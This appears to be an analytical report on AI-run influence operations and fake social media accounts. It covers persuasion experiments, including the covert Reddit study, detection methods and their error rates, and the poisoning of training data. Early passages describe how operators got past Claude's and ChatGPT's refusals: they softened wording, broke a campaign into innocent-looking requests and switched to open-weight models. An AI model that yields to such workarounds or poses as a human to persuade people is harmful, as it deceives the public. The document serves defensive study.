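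Whether a model helps depends partly on how much of the plan the request reveals. In its test, Anthropic requested an entire voter suppression campaign, which plainly broke the company's rules. A request for a short comment about electricity prices looks harmless, and thousands of people might make it for honest reasons. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Takaichi but later polished a report on it. It also helped the "Data Center Bandwagon" group with comments about power bills, but refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying.

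Some operators changed their requests after Claude refused. When Claude identified a document for the Malaysian platform as material for political defamation, the operator proposed milder wording and continued. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them. The operator then switched to claims from anonymous sources. The refusals prevented some of the worst material but did not stop either operation.

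Safeguards may affect highly automated operations more than assisted ones. An employee can split a campaign into innocent-looking requests and combine the answers by hand. An agent that runs the campaign needs more information about the goal, which can make the model more likely to refuse. Someone who wants that much automation can avoid these refusals by using an open-weight model. The US officials said most of the operators in the Times story had switched the safeguards off.

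### Why published cases over-represent commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic can investigate what people do with their models because the requests pass through their servers. They can read the prompts, link accounts that behave alike and ban the users. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once an operator runs a copy on private hardware.

"Cyber special operations" shows how much a provider can miss. The content that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. OpenAI discovered the operation because one participant used ChatGPT to work on the plans and paperwork. If that person had edited the reports with DeepSeek, which the teams reportedly had on their own machines, OpenAI might never have learned of it.

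The distortion could be large. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 operations use commercial models and 50 use open-weight ones. The commercial providers catch 20 of the operations that use their models. They also notice two of the open-weight operations, because someone in each uses a commercial chatbot for office work. The providers' reports would then describe 22 operations, of which only two, or 9%, relied on open-weight models, compared with a true share of 50%.

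The reports may also make operations look less automated than they are. An employee who meets a refusal or a ban can ask again or open another account, but either could halt a system meant to run unattended. Operators who want the most automation therefore have the most reason to choose open-weight models, which they can use without providers seeing them. In its June report on the "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" groups, OpenAI found it ironic that the operators had used American models to criticise American AI, and could not tell why they had not used Chinese ones.

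Other biases work in the opposite direction. Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, which probably makes the average misuse of Claude look more sophisticated than it is. A provider also sees operations at the planning stage, and some never go further. Anthropic can't see an operation once it goes live, so it has to rely on platforms and outside researchers to learn what happened next.

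Platforms, and to some extent outside researchers, can see fake accounts whichever model wrote their posts. Two Six Technologies, an American company that tracks Russian and Chinese accounts on X, found little sign of a surge in fake accounts between 2024 and 2026. The number of active fake accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country, and they posted about half as often by the end of the period. Operators tended to reuse old accounts for new campaigns instead of creating more. The company concluded that operators had not widely adopted AI agents to open accounts, perhaps because they lacked the skills or X was well enough protected.

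These figures are a useful check on the Times story because they don't depend on what the AI companies can see. But the company can count only the accounts it recognises as fake, and it might miss accounts run by a good agent. The figures also leave out Iran and Israel, and the other three platforms where the agents in the Times story opened accounts.

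## Whether these accounts change opinions

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI-run accounts could change minds on a very large scale. Experiments leave little doubt that AI can persuade people who agree to talk with it, but there is much less evidence that fake accounts persuade people who did not seek a discussion.

### The swarm argument

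Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, and pursue shared goals while varying what they say. The agents also adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents can pass as independent people.
2. They can enter many communities at once.
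3. People judge what is normal, and partly what is true, from what others seem to think.
4. So a large number of false voices can shift beliefs and norms.

There is good evidence that a single agent can pass as a person, since people in several experiments did no better than chance at spotting bots. Passing as many independent people is harder. A reader might find each of forty personas believable and still notice that they all joined in the same month and make the same points. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to avoid this by varying their slang, pictures and posting times. However, the simulated operators in the USC experiment mostly reshared one another's posts, a pattern that exposes networks.

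Schroeder and colleagues cite a simulation by Truong and colleagues to support the claim that agents can enter many communities. But the simulation assumed a level of infiltration, so it can't show that real operators would reach that level. Schroeder and colleagues also note that an earlier campaign had limited reach, as 1% of users saw 70% of what the Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016. They attribute such limits partly to the cost and slow pace of human work. AI could overcome both, but it can't supply followers.

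Synthetic consensus could work even on sensible people, because what others seem to think can be good evidence. If a question has two possible answers and each of 101 people, judging independently, has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so it is reasonable to trust them. But if one operator writes for all 101 accounts, a reader who reasons the same way will be misled about how many people agree. The accounts' agreement is then no better evidence than one person's opinion, even if the operator is honest.

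Norms can also change under pressure from a minority. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which small online groups agreed on a name for a face in a photograph. People working for the researchers then insisted on a different name, and could overturn the group's choice once they made up about a quarter of the group. But the participants earned money by matching one another and had no reason to prefer either name. People care more about abortion or immigration, and probably give more weight to friends than to strangers. Also, no known network of fake accounts has come anywhere near making up a quarter of a community.

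Even if agents can do all this, they could have only a tiny effect on beliefs. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that researchers detected no effect of the 2016 Twitter operation on opinions or turnout, but add that the operation also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust. They say that whether the harms occur will depend partly on platform design and people's growing scepticism.

A study cited as evidence that AI can shift deep-seated beliefs found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that *Science* has since flagged the study over a mismatch between the manuscript and the published analysis. According to the notice, a reanalysis gave results of similar size, so the finding will probably stand. The larger problem is that the study tested one chatbot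 reasoning with one person, which is weak evidence of how a crowd of invented people who seem to agree would affect opinions.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich experiment came closer to real sock puppets, because the participants didn't know they were dealing with AI or taking part in research. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta".

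*Can AI Change Your View* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes how their accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. Software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For personalised replies, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For all three kinds, the system drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best. A researcher then checked that reply for harmful content.

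| Type of reply | What the model had to work with | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the poster's inferred traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | The post, with training on earlier replies that had won deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The one-point gap between personalised and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that operators gain much from studying a target's history before arguing with them. Training the model to sound like the forum's successful members seems to have made it less persuasive, though still more persuasive than the average human commenter.

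That average includes people who hurriedly wrote a single sentence, and the human commenters chose which posts to answer, whereas the AI accounts were assigned theirs. The researchers therefore also compared the AI with individual users who had commented at least 30 times. The personalised replies did better than about 99% of these users, and better than 98% of a smaller group with a long record of earning deltas, so careless commenters can't explain the result.

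The deltas themselves are weaker evidence. These posters had asked strangers to change their minds, which people rarely do in a Facebook argument about immigration. A delta is easy to give and may mean only that a reply raised a good point. The researchers did not report whether anyone still held the new view a month later. They also excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 results, fewer than half the original number. If users deleted posts more often after certain kinds of discussion, the rates could be too high or too low.

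The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or about 8%. The accounts posted more comments than there were posts, so follow-up comments probably explain the lower rate.

The experiment's most important gap for understanding sock puppets is that it did not separate the effect of the argument from that of the persona. According to *META*, the forum moderators' announcement (CMV Mod Team, 2025), AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care abroad. None of the three groups received the same arguments from an account with no invented past or from one that admitted to being AI, so it is unclear how much the false biographies contributed to persuasion, if at all.

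The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. But Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service before the moderators made the experiment public.

### The ethical objections and the abandoned paper

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. They told the forum's users in April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. They also said, in a Reddit comment quoted in a press report in the AI Incident Database, that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. That is hard to reconcile with one of the moderators' examples, in which an AI account accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds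 of deaths.

The moderators objected mainly that people had not consented to being psychologically manipulated or profiled by software. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who hadn't consented. That method avoids deceiving people, but it can't show how they would have responded to a covert account. The moderators also said that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" that the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

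Outside researchers were just as critical of the experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

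The university's ethics committee had warned that the project would be "exceptionally" challenging, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university initially defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal.

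404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit then banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands, and that the researchers decided not to publish. The university said the researchers made this decision voluntarily, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The summary still circulates, so people still cite its persuasion rates, though no full paper explains how the researchers obtained them.

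### Persuading people who have agreed to talk

Researchers who ask for consent can measure people's attitudes before and after a conversation. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two large experiments from 2025, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point and suggests that AI persuasion can have a much larger effect. One experiment had more than 2,300 participants in the United States, who knew they were talking to an AI. The other had almost 77,000 participants and covered 707 political issues.

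Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with increasingly skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, then rated it again. The researchers measured each shift against that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political:

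| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped to choose the issues, were paid for research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations.

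The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

A sock puppet posing as a retired miner will not seem human for long if it answers every comment with 300 words in under a second. To keep the persona believable, an operator has to give up that speed and length, which are much of what makes AI more persuasive than experts. The persona is still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and one operator can run a thousand of them.

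The setting makes every persuader in the table, human or AI, look more effective than they would be on X. Participants had signed up for the conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, while a stranger on X can stop reading after the first line.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

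The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, these effects were equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect was not reliably different from zero.

Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did, the average effect on them was

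0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations.

That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a lack of opportunities can't fully explain the difference. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much weaker than a conversation devoted to the subject.

Velez and colleagues were studying what an AI company might do to its own users, and their results may not carry over to fake accounts. A sock puppet can go straight to a thread about basic income instead of waiting for someone to mention it, and it can bring along other accounts that agree. But the study's participants were more obliging than any sock puppet operator's audience, because they had come to trust the chatbot and the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

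### What real campaigns have achieved

Investigators who study live campaigns can seldom survey the audience before and after, so they usually measure how far the material spread. OpenAI uses the six-category Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. A Category One operation stays on one platform and within one community. A Category Two operation either appears on several platforms or spreads to new communities on one, and a Category Three operation does both. An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media repeat its claims and Category Five when celebrities do. Category Six covers operations that provoke a policy response or some other concrete action, or that call for violence.

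OpenAI placed the "Tech and Tariffs" operation in Category One, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement. It has mostly given other operations low ratings too. The scale is useful for deciding which operations deserve attention, but it doesn't measure persuasion. An operation would rank near the top if a celebrity repeated its false story to millions of people, even if none of them believed it.

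Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Cheap Tricks*, written for Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations. They reviewed well-documented campaigns that used AI and found that operators were producing more material, faster, but its quality remained low. Some fake news sites published articles with the AI prompts still in them, and a network that disguised Chinese state television reports left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures. Judging by public engagement figures, these campaigns reached few real people. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that earlier expectations of more sophisticated, convincing operations were largely overstated.

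The review is from November 2025. The International Burke Institute's personas, which Meta described in 2026, were more elaborate than most of these examples. The review also covers only campaigns that investigators had caught, and those may have been the more careless ones.

Some evidence also suggests that AI need not make propaganda less credible. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a Russia-linked site that had begun to use AI, and Schroeder and colleagues cite it as evidence that operators can produce more without losing credibility. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns affect public opinion. That seems right, given how few studies measure opinion at all.

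Some campaigns may succeed without changing opinions. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interview Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who studied Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Linvill and Warren measured the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also contained a telltale word from a story, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". Across 11 stories, this share was close to zero before each story appeared and averaged 8% in the week afterwards.

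That is a large effect for a campaign of this kind, although the count presumably includes people who mocked or debunked the stories. Linvill argues that changing the conversation can matter as much as changing minds, because politicians may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. But the Russians usually relied on influencers to introduce the stories, so the result is weak evidence of what a thousand personas with no followers could do.

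### Harm without a large audience

Harassment can work even if only its target sees it. If 200 fake accounts each send a journalist an insult that nobody else reads, the journalist still has to deal with 200 insults. The users behind "Data Center Bandwagon" tried to harass several Chinese political commentators. Schroeder and colleagues fear that AI will make this kind of abuse easy to produce and tailor it to each victim, and that targets may withdraw from public life before anyone shows that their critics are fake. This is plausible, but an operator's request for insults shows only what the operator wanted. To show harm, researchers would need to establish whether the targets received the messages, and whether they posted less or gave up their work as a result.

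Fake accounts can also make people distrust real ones. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure, since news of a fake network can spread as much confusion as the network did. Users may then dismiss genuine opponents as bots. The Reddit experiment is a small example. Many people who had never encountered one of its AI accounts learned from the moderators' post that they might have, and some of the roughly 1,500 comments on the post discussed trust. A fall in the number of people posting, or in the number of deltas they gave to unfamiliar accounts, would be better evidence of lasting damage than angry comments. Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the fake accounts from the effect of publicity about them, including researchers' own warnings.

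Finally, some material may be intended for machines. Schroeder and colleagues use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false material so that future language models learn from it. They cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. Low engagement would not mean that such a network had failed, because it is aimed at the programs that collect text for AI companies.

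AI tools have reportedly repeated propaganda. On 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which appeared 13 days later, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video. Thirteen days is very little time to train and release a new model, so the tools more likely found the claims through a web search, and the case doesn't show that propaganda has altered what models learn in training. Researchers could test for that by switching off web search and checking whether models trained on the material repeat its claims more often than models trained without it. They would still need to find out how many users asked about those claims and believed the answers.

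## Telling a generated account from a person

Ideally, platforms would identify fake accounts by checking whether the person described in a profile is real, but software cannot determine this from the profile and some posts. Detectors instead estimate whether software runs the account or whether a language model wrote its posts, but neither answer establishes whether the identity is false.

### What one account reveals

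The profile holds several clues. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, studied 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. The bots were 1,429 days old on average, and the human accounts were 2,420 days old. The bots also had fewer followers, and 60% of them still used the default profile design, compared with 22% of the human accounts. An operator can write a new biography in seconds but can't change the date an account opened, except by buying an older account.

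The human accounts were unusual, however. Twitter had verified 46% of them, at a time when a badge usually meant a public figure, and they typically had nearly 10,000 followers, so the study partly compared bots with celebrities. An ordinary person with a new account and few followers may look more like the bots than like the people in the study.

Profile photos can contain traces of the software that made them. Generative adversarial networks place the eyes at the same point in every portrait, which is hard to notice in one picture but obvious when several are side by side. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) collected 1,420 fake Twitter accounts with such faces for *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*. They found clear defects in about 60% of the pictures they checked, such as earrings that merged with the ear. Some accounts also paired a face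 with a name that didn't seem to fit, but the researchers warn that judging people this way can be inaccurate and biased. Newer image generators avoid these faults, so a photo without them may still be generated.

Many text detectors use a language model to measure perplexity, which is how hard each word is to predict from the words before it. Models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has lower perplexity than human writing. But people also write predictably when they are being polite or have a small vocabulary, and a post of five words gives a detector very little to measure.

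An account's pattern of activity can also help show whether it is generated. In Katyal's data, bots posted 25.7 times a day on average and humans 4.8, though a few extremely busy bots account for much of the difference. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the order of actions. It represents an account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, then compresses the string like a file. A repetitive string such as ORPORPORPORP shrinks a lot, while a person's history is usually more irregular and shrinks less. This method probably works best against software that follows fixed rules. A model that decides separately what to do about each post, as Claude did for the commercial influence service, would presumably leave a less regular string.

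### How a classifier combines the clues

Each clue is weak by itself. In Katyal's data, the default profile design was about 2.7 times as common among bots as among humans (60% ÷ 22%), and the lack of a verified badge was about 1.8 times as common (99% ÷ 54%). If the two were independent, the combination would be

2.7 × 1.8 ≈ 5

times as common among bots. They probably aren't independent, because public figures with badges also tend to customise their profiles. Multiplying the two figures would then count some of the same evidence twice.

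A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new cases, can allow for these overlaps. Katyal mainly used random forests, each with 300 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account is less than a year old, and the forest combines the trees' results into one score.

Katyal measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier using only account history reached 0.977, one using only text reached 0.830 and one using both reached 0.981. The text classifier mostly counted things like links and hashtags in the biography and a single post, so its lower AUC doesn't show that wording is useless for detecting bots.

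### The fox8 network

The fox8 network showed how badly existing detectors could do against bots that used a language model. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found it in 12,226 tweets that 9,112 accounts posted between October 2022 and April 2023. Most of these accounts were probably not bots, since 76 in a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites. Those links led the researchers to a network of 1,140 accounts, which they named fox8 after one of the sites.

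The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency. The three websites posed as news outlets, took their articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The bots posted stolen selfies and followed one another, and they replied to each other's tweets. They averaged 74 followers. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so their creation dates would not have aroused suspicion.

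The researchers found 1,205 tweets in which ChatGPT had identified itself. About 81% were refusals to write something harmful, and 12% came from requests it couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so the 81% does not mean that most of the operator's requests were for harmful content.

Botometer, a widely used detector that uses more than 1,000 features of an account, rated nearly all the bots as human. Its developers had trained that version before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero, a commercial text detector, did no better. It gave a near-zero probability of being AI-generated even to the tweets in which ChatGPT had identified itself.

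OpenAI's own text detector was more promising on the 1,140 bots, but it also flagged many accounts that didn't look suspicious. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account's tweets and chose the cut-off, 52.7 out of 100, that best separated the bots from an equal number of human accounts. The F1 score, which combines the share of bots caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.84 out of 1. The same cut-off flagged 815 (41%) of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts. When Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector scored both "thank you" and "amen" above 60.

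### How common generated faces were

Two research teams have used image clues to estimate how many Twitter accounts had generated faces. Yang, Singh and Menczer used software to search the profile pictures of 254,275 accounts that tweeted on 1 June 2023, flagging those that showed a single face with its eyes in the position typical of generated faces. Two of the researchers examined the 1,181 flagged pictures and agreed that 54 were very likely generated, or 113 including those they considered only likely. That is between 0.021% and 0.044% of active accounts, or roughly 8,500 to 17,900 accounts on a typical day.

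For *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024), Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the same kind of face and ran it on almost 15 million Twitter profile pictures from March 2023. It flagged 7,723, or 0.052%, of which the researchers estimated only 1.4% were real photos. The flagged accounts tended to be newer and have fewer followers than other accounts, and Twitter suspended them more often. Many had been created in bulk shortly before the study. Large groups of them posted near-identical messages about giveaways, cryptocurrency or pornography, and some discussed politics, including the war in Ukraine.

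Two different methods gave similar results, which is reassuring, but both looked only for faces from one family of generators. Neither counted stolen photos, pictures from newer generators or accounts that never posted. The figures are best read as a minimum for 2023 and are a poor guide to how common generated faces are now.

### Detectors in 2026

TRACE-Bot, which appeared in April 2026, combines most of these clues. It uses GPT-2 to turn the text of a profile into numbers. A second network processes follower counts and other profile data, the compressed action string, and two text detectors' scores for the account's tweets. A final network uses the output of both to estimate the probability that the account is a bot.

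Wang and colleagues tested the detector on the fox8 accounts and on BotSim-24, a dataset with 1,000 human accounts and 1,906 bots from a simulation. Its accuracy was 98.46% on fox8 and 97.50% on BotSim-24, compared with 98.03% and 97.00% for the best of 11 earlier detectors. The fox8 test used only 456 accounts, so the detector classified about two more accounts correctly than the best earlier one.

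The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. With profile data alone, the system was just as accurate on fox8 and more accurate on BotSim-24 (99%). Without profile data, accuracy fell to 92.8% on fox8 and 78.3% on BotSim-24. These results may reflect the datasets more than bots in general. The fox8 bots apparently had one operator, and their biographies often mentioned cryptocurrency, while the human accounts came from datasets that researchers had collected years earlier. A classifier could separate the two groups by recognising cryptocurrency biographies, without learning anything about language models.

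Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, a study from June 2026, relied on text alone. They took 73,521 real messages in 17 languages from Reddit and Telegram. Two open-weight models then wrote a substitute for each message, imitating the person who had posted it. The researchers trained several detectors to tell the real messages from the imitations and compared them with existing ones. The table gives the best AUC in each group:

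| | One message | Whole account |
|---|---|---|
| New detectors, on the researchers' data | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Existing detectors, on the researchers' data | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| New detectors, on fox8 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Existing detectors, on fox8 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Single fox8 messages were still hard to classify, but averaging the scores of 20 messages from the same account was enough to reach an AUC of about 0.97. Averaging works because random errors partly cancel out. Over 100 messages, they shrink to about a tenth of their original size, though averaging does not reduce errors that go in the same direction every time.

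The new detectors did worse on short messages, on text from the larger of the two models, and on Chinese, where the best AUC was 0.73. Trokhymovych and colleagues caution that fox8 has become an easy test, because it is old and contains only bots that exposed themselves. They note that Yang and Menczer had tried a detector that OpenAI later withdrew because it was unreliable.

Operators who adapt to a detector can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) built LSABRE, which combines the judgements of several language models to limit this loss. They tested it on 2,000 Twitter accounts from the TwiBot-20 dataset, half of them bots. Under attack, LSABRE was about 86% accurate and wrongly flagged about 13% of the human accounts. These results are probably a better guide than TRACE-Bot's scores to how a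 detector would perform against a determined opponent. But TwiBot-20 dates from before ChatGPT, so most of its bots presumably used older methods of writing.

### Whether simulated bots resemble real ones

Researchers rarely know for certain which live accounts use a language model, so they often simulate bots instead. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini play 45,745 accounts arguing about an invented songwriting contest. They compared the resulting 77,037 posts with data on about 200 million real X users:

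| Average per post | Generated bots | Real bots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other users | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |

On all of these measures, the real bots were much closer to people than to the generated bots. A detector trained on the generated bots might score highly by flagging posts with lots of hashtags and no emotion, but miss most of the real bots.

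Some of the differences came from the simulation's design, such as prompts that asked for hashtags. When Ng and Carley added sample tweets to the prompts, positive words rose to 0.53 per post and negative words to 0.58, still far below the real figures. They used only one small model. An operator who wanted angry posts would presumably ask for them. The real bots were also of all kinds, and those that use language models may well differ from the rest. The study is good evidence that one simulation was unrealistic, but it can't show what real generated bots look like.

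Benchmarks for bot detection were poor even before language models ran bots. Hays and Schutzman (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that very simple rules did almost as well as the best detectors on most Twitter bot datasets. Detectors trained on these datasets had mostly learned how each dataset's creators collected and labelled the accounts, and they did not perform well on new datasets.

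Trokhymovych and colleagues found a similar drop with detectors of generated text. One existing detector had an AUC of 0.999 on data like its training data but only 0.620 on fox8 messages, and another fell from 0.974 to 0.582. Their own detectors, trained on imitations of particular people in particular conversations, did better on fox8, so careful simulation seems to help. A more convincing benchmark would use accounts that platforms had recently removed for taking part in real operations, and human accounts from the same discussions and dates.

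### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if fakes are rare. Suppose that a test catches 95% of fake accounts and wrongly flags 5% of real people, and that a platform applies it to a million accounts. The result depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that really are fake:

| Base rate | Fakes flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are right |
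|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

The test is equally good in all three rows. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of fakes it catches and *f* the share of real people it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

(*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

The first row has the same mix as the fox8 dataset, which is half bots. The second is close to the overall share of fake accounts on Facebook. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of daily active people worldwide in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. These figures cover every kind of fake account, and generated personas are presumably a small part of them, so the third row may be more realistic for anyone looking only for such personas. The studies of generated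 faces found even lower shares, from 0.02% to 0.05%.

Meta also took action against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Each total covers three months of enforcement, while the percentages estimate how many fakes were active on an average day. The increase could mean that Meta got better at finding fakes, people tried to create more of them, or both. Wang and colleagues cite an older estimate that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots, but this measures automation and includes accounts that are open about it.

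By the same calculation, most flags from current detectors would be wrong where the accounts sought are rare. TRACE-Bot's fox8 scores imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of 228 human accounts, or about 1.8%. If it did equally well on a platform where 0.1% of accounts were the kind sought, about 5% of its flags would be right. With LSABRE's error rates and a base rate of 5%, about a quarter of flags would be right.

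The eye-position test caught 99.4% of known fakes and wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of accounts, yet the researchers confirmed fewer than 10% of its flags. Ricker and colleagues avoided this problem because their method wrongly flagged only about seven pictures in every million. Their task was easier, though, because the generator they targeted left consistent traces in its pictures. No text detector comes close to that error rate on short posts.

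A platform can use a quick test to narrow the search, then have people check the results. In the third row of the table, reviewers would have to check 50,900 accounts to find 950 fakes, which would take about 1,700 hours at two minutes each. They would also make mistakes, since people are often no better than chance at recognising bots from what they write.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Some real people are much more likely than others to have a detector flag their accounts as fake. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which seven text detectors labelled more than half of the English essays by second-language writers as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that every detector got wrong had especially low perplexity, perhaps because a writer with a smaller vocabulary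 makes more predictable word choices. The detectors flagged fewer of the second-language essays after ChatGPT improved their word choice.

Newer evidence suggests that the rate at which second-language writers are wrongly flagged depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by second-language writers from 2018 to 2022, almost all from before ChatGPT. The share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. The two text detectors whose scores TRACE-Bot uses, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, flagged 25.2% and 99.9%. TRACE-Bot's own error rate could be much lower, because it treats the scores as evidence rather than a final decision and because tweets are very different from academic papers. The study also had no comparison group of native speakers, so it doesn't show that they would have been flagged less often.

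Park and colleagues also tested professionally edited versions of the same manuscripts. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate to 31.6% but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. An honest writer therefore can't know which style will look human. A detector called Binoculars flagged almost nobody, but a multilingual version of it did only modestly better than guessing on Trokhymovych and colleagues' social media messages (an AUC of 0.67).

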